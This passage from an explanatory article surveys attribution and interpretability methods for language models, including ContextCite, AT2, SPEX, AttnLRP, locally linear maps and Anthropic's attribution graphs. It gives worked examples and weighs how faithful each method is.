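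Trinh and colleagues also tested the methods on models that had already learned facts in their context. They trained models further on cybersecurity texts, then asked questions with six passages as context, three of them from those texts. Each method ranked the passages for the model before and after this training. The overlap between the two rankings was 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical. For ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM, the scores also tended to fall after training.

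They call these attributions unfaithful, because a passage that supports the answer should keep its score. But the extra training changed the model. If it can now answer without the passage, deleting the passage affects the answer less, and a faithful attribution should give it a lower score. The experiment does show that a low score can mean either that the passage is irrelevant or that it supports an answer the model could have given anyway. Someone who wants citations for checking a claim needs to know which, and none of the four methods could distinguish the two kinds of passage better than guessing.

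### Cheaper proxies

ContextCite's 32 runs make an explanation about 32 times as expensive as the answer. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, reduce this cost with a method called AT2. It gives each attention head a coefficient θ and scores a source as

the sum over all heads of θ × (attention from the answer to the source).

The coefficients come from the same kind of deletion experiment, but AT2 learns them once per model and reuses them for every prompt. Training takes about 64,000 runs, as many as it would take to explain 2,000 answers with 32 runs each. After that, each explanation takes less than half the time of a single run. AT2 performed about as well as proxies fitted separately to each answer with many runs, and consistently beat the gradient and average attention.

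An AT2 explanation looks like an attention map, but its scores come from a proxy trained to predict the effects of deletions. The scores don't predict the size of those effects, because AT2's training maximises a correlation, which would be the same if every score were ten times as large. Users also can't check an individual explanation without running some deletions themselves.

*RoPE-LIME* (2026) further reduces how often the expensive model must run. A large closed model writes the text, and a smaller open model then supplies all the probabilities for the linear fit. The attributions therefore describe how the small model uses the prompt. They apply to the large model only if the two respond to deletions in similar ways, which a good fit to the small model can't show.

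### Proxies that include interactions

Other successors use proxy models that are not linear. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the review "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that assign one number to each word give positive scores to both "never" and "fails", although the praise comes from their combination. To capture such combinations, SPEX adds terms for groups of features.

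The "not good" example from the section on LIME shows how. The score for "negative" was 0.95 for the whole review, 0.50 for "not" alone, 0.05 for "good" alone and 0.50 for an empty review. Let a be +1 if "not" is present and −1 if it is missing, and let b do the same for "good". Then

f = 0.5 + 0.225a + 0.225ab

is exactly right for all four. Without the last term, the best fit had an R² of 0.50. This way of writing f is a Fourier transform, and it may need as many terms as there are combinations of features. SPEX assumes that only a few terms are large and finds them with a technique from error-correcting codes, in which engineers recover a message from a noisy signal.

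For 100 features, SPEX needs about 20,000 model runs. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) cut this by a factor of about ten in *ProxySPEX*. They noticed that when a group of words has a large joint effect, its smaller subgroups usually have large effects too. Boosted decision trees, which add up many small trees, learn such patterns well, so ProxySPEX fits the trees to the model's outputs on masked prompts and then extracts the largest Fourier terms from them.

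On unseen masks, the explanations were about 15% to 25% more faithful, measured by R², than those of a Lasso fit like ContextCite's. The Lasso fit stopped improving as the number of runs grew, which suggests that the missing interactions limited its faithfulness. But the experiments used between about 1,800 and 7,200 runs for a context of 128 sentences, and the resulting explanation had around 200 terms. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) accepts the gain in faithfulness but finds complex combinations of words hard for researchers to interpret. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) presents a related method, ProxySHAP, which computes interaction scores without first discarding the smaller Fourier terms.

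With enough terms, a proxy can match the model on every masked version of a prompt. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) proves this for its own proxy and interprets the proxy's terms, called interactions, as patterns of reasoning inside the model. The match is weak support for that interpretation, because a proxy with one term for every combination of the prompt's parts can reproduce any list of outputs. In the paper's experiments, the interactions also changed a great deal between two prompts with the same meaning, even when the model's output didn't. The model may have reached the same answer in two ways, or the terms may describe one wording so closely that they carry little information about another.

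### Gradients and relevance in transformers

Gradients are harder to interpret for text than for images. An image gradient describes small changes that can be made to the image, such as brightening a pixel slightly. A language model represents each token by a long list of numbers called an embedding, and the gradient describes tiny changes to those numbers. A slightly altered embedding generally isn't the embedding of any token, so editing the prompt usually can't produce the change.

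*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes how layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which splits the score among the inputs, also works on transformers. Attention and normalisation (which rescales a list of numbers by its typical size) make the score harder to split than in an image classifier, because they multiply or divide quantities that all depend on the input.

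AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, has special rules for both. As *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) explains, a version of it can be written as

input × modified gradient,

where the modification changes how the backward pass treats the nonlinear steps. One backward pass therefore gives a score for every token, with no deletions at all.

Researchers are still developing the method. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) attaches LRP's rules to a network's basic operations, so that engineers needn't rewrite them for each architecture. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that LRP should also assign scores to token positions. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) examines the gap between LRP's scores and the effects of removing inputs, which matters to anyone who uses the scores to predict those effects. The ContextCite and AT2 experiments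 don't include AttnLRP, so their results against plain gradients don't show how AttnLRP would compare with a fitted proxy.

### An exact linear map for one prompt

All the proxies so far approximate the model. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) shows that, for a given prompt, a language model's whole computation can be written as a linear map with almost no error by treating certain parts of the computation as constants.

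Many language models use an activation function called Swish, which is x × sigmoid(x). The sigmoid is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. At x = 2, the sigmoid is 0.88 and Swish is 1.76. If we hold the sigmoid fixed at 0.88, the function becomes 0.88x, which is linear and still gives 1.76 at x = 2. Golden does the same with the attention weights and with the number that normalisation divides by. The embedding that the model outputs is then

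y = J₀x₀ + J₁x₁ + … + J_k x_k,

where x₀ to x_k are the embeddings of the prompt's tokens and each J is a matrix, a table of weights. There is no intercept, and the model's output doesn't change, because only the calculation of the gradient treats those parts as constants.

Golden tested several families of open models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the precise number format, the error in reproducing the output was about a millionth of the output's typical size. Multiplying the ordinary gradient by the input doesn't reproduce the output.

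A map that is exact at one prompt can still be inaccurate for nearby prompts. The table compares Swish with the frozen line 0.88x and with the Taylor line at x = 2, which uses Swish's true slope there, 1.09.

| x | Swish | Frozen line | Taylor line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.76 | 1.76 | 1.76 |
| 1.9 | 1.65 | 1.67 | 1.65 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.42 |

When x changes from 2 to 1.9, the Taylor line is still right to two decimals, but the frozen line is already off in the second. The frozen slope is too low because it holds the sigmoid fixed, when the sigmoid also changes with x. The frozen line does pass through the correct value at 0, so it has the sum property for a baseline of zero.

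It is also easy to make a linear map exact at a single input. Any number y equals (y/x) × x as long as x isn't zero. Likewise, for any list of numbers that aren't all zero and any target list, some matrix turns the first into the second. Golden's map is more than a trick because its weights come from the model's own layers, so it might reveal something about how those layers work.

The full map is too large to read. In the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, each token has a 3,072 by 3,072 matrix, which contains over nine million weights. Golden finds that a few directions in each matrix account for most of its effect, and translates those directions into words. For "The bridge out of Marin is the", these words include "bridge", "highway" and "Golden". In a pilot test, Golden took the map for "The Golden Gate" from a middle layer, applied it to a different prompt, "Here is a painting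 of the", and mixed the result into the model's computation. The model then continued the prompt with the Golden Gate Bridge. This suggests that the map contains something about the concept, but three published examples are too few to show how reliably it does.

Golden acknowledges that the correct map would be extremely different a short distance away from the input. The paper treats this as less important for language models because prompts contain only real tokens, never the points between them. That is a fair reply about tiny changes, but removing a word produces another real prompt, and the original prompt's map can't reliably show how the model would respond to it. Anyone who wants to know would have to run the model on the new prompt, which answers the question without a map.

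### Replacement models and attribution graphs

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses a proxy for the inside of a network. In each layer of a transformer, attention moves information between tokens, and then a small network called an MLP processes each token separately. A single neuron in an MLP often responds to several unrelated concepts, which makes it hard to interpret. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a substitute, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the MLPs' outputs from a large set of units called features. Here a feature is part of the network, not the prompt. A penalty during training keeps most features inactive at any one time, so the active ones are often easier to name. One feature, for example, represents "Texas".

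Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives a *replacement model*. The largest one built for an 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test was deliberately difficult, leaving out prompts where the original was wrong or at least 80% confident. The mismatches arose partly because small errors in early layers can grow in later ones.

To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore build a *local* replacement model. They hold the attention weights and normalisation fixed, as Golden does, and add the transcoder's error back in at each layer and token. If an MLP outputs 3.0 and the transcoder gives 2.6, the error term is 0.4. The local model matches the original exactly on this prompt because, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains, the error terms absorb whatever the transcoder fails to capture. The match would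 be exact even if the transcoder were bad, so it is not evidence of the transcoder's quality.

The error terms also stay fixed when another part of the network changes. Suppose that switching off an earlier feature lowers the MLP's true output to 1.0 and the transcoder's to 1.2. The local model still adds the old error of 0.4 and gives 1.6, which is further from the true output than the transcoder's 1.2. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which also becomes less reliable away from the point where it was computed.

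An *attribution graph* shows how the features in the local model affect one another. The strength of each connection is the activity of the earlier feature times a weight, and the connections into a feature add up to its total input. In one example, the model completes the acronym for the fictional "National Digital Analytics Group" after the letter N. The graph contains paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features for the letters D, A and G, and from there to the answer "DAG". A full graph can have millions of connections. Pruning typically removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by 20%, but the pruned graph can still have tens of thousands of connections.

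The graph doesn't show why the model attended to some tokens more than others, because its attention weights are constants. In the graph for the acronym example, "National" has almost no influence on the answer. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mainly affects attention, which the graph can't show.

### Interventions as the test

The replacement model may reach the same output through different steps, so researchers check the graph by intervening in the original model. They shift its internal activity in the direction of a feature and see whether other features and the output change as the graph implies. In a well-known case recounted in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), the graph for a question with the answer "Austin" contains a "Texas" feature. When researchers suppress that feature and insert one for California, the model answers "Sacramento".

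An attribution graph is therefore meant to predict the effects of changes to the model's internal activity, not to the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues report that the results of such changes are generally "qualitatively consistent" with the graphs, with some deviations. This supports using the graphs to forecast which features will respond and in which direction, but it is weaker evidence for the sizes of the connections. Because the graph holds attention fixed, it isn't meant to predict the answer to a reworded question.

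*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* objects that matching outputs can't establish matching mechanisms, because two different mechanisms may produce the same outputs in every test. This is a good reason not to rely on output agreement. Interventions address part of the objection because they measure effects in the original model. The switch from Austin to Sacramento is good evidence that something corresponding to "Texas" affects the original model's answer, but it doesn't show that the model contains every step between "Texas" and the answer in the graph.

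Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software for making these graphs for popular open models, and others have since measured their own replacement models. *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness score of 0.95 for GPT-2 and a small Llama model. The replacement score is roughly the share of influence that travels from the prompt to the answer through features rather than error terms. Completeness is the corresponding share of the inputs to individual nodes. About a fifth of the influence on an answer therefore still passes through errors that nobody has interpreted. Both scores measure the graph, not how the original model responds to interventions, which still has to be tested separately.

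*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) also measured output agreement, using transcoders for models of four sizes. For the smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, the replacement model's top prediction matched the original's 98.7% of the time. This isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 50%, which came from a different model and from prompts chosen to exclude confident predictions. The paper found no circuit for one task in the smallest model, and concludes that a poor transcoder can't be the reason. High agreement makes that explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because a replacement model can predict the same token as the original while missing the mechanism the researchers were looking for.
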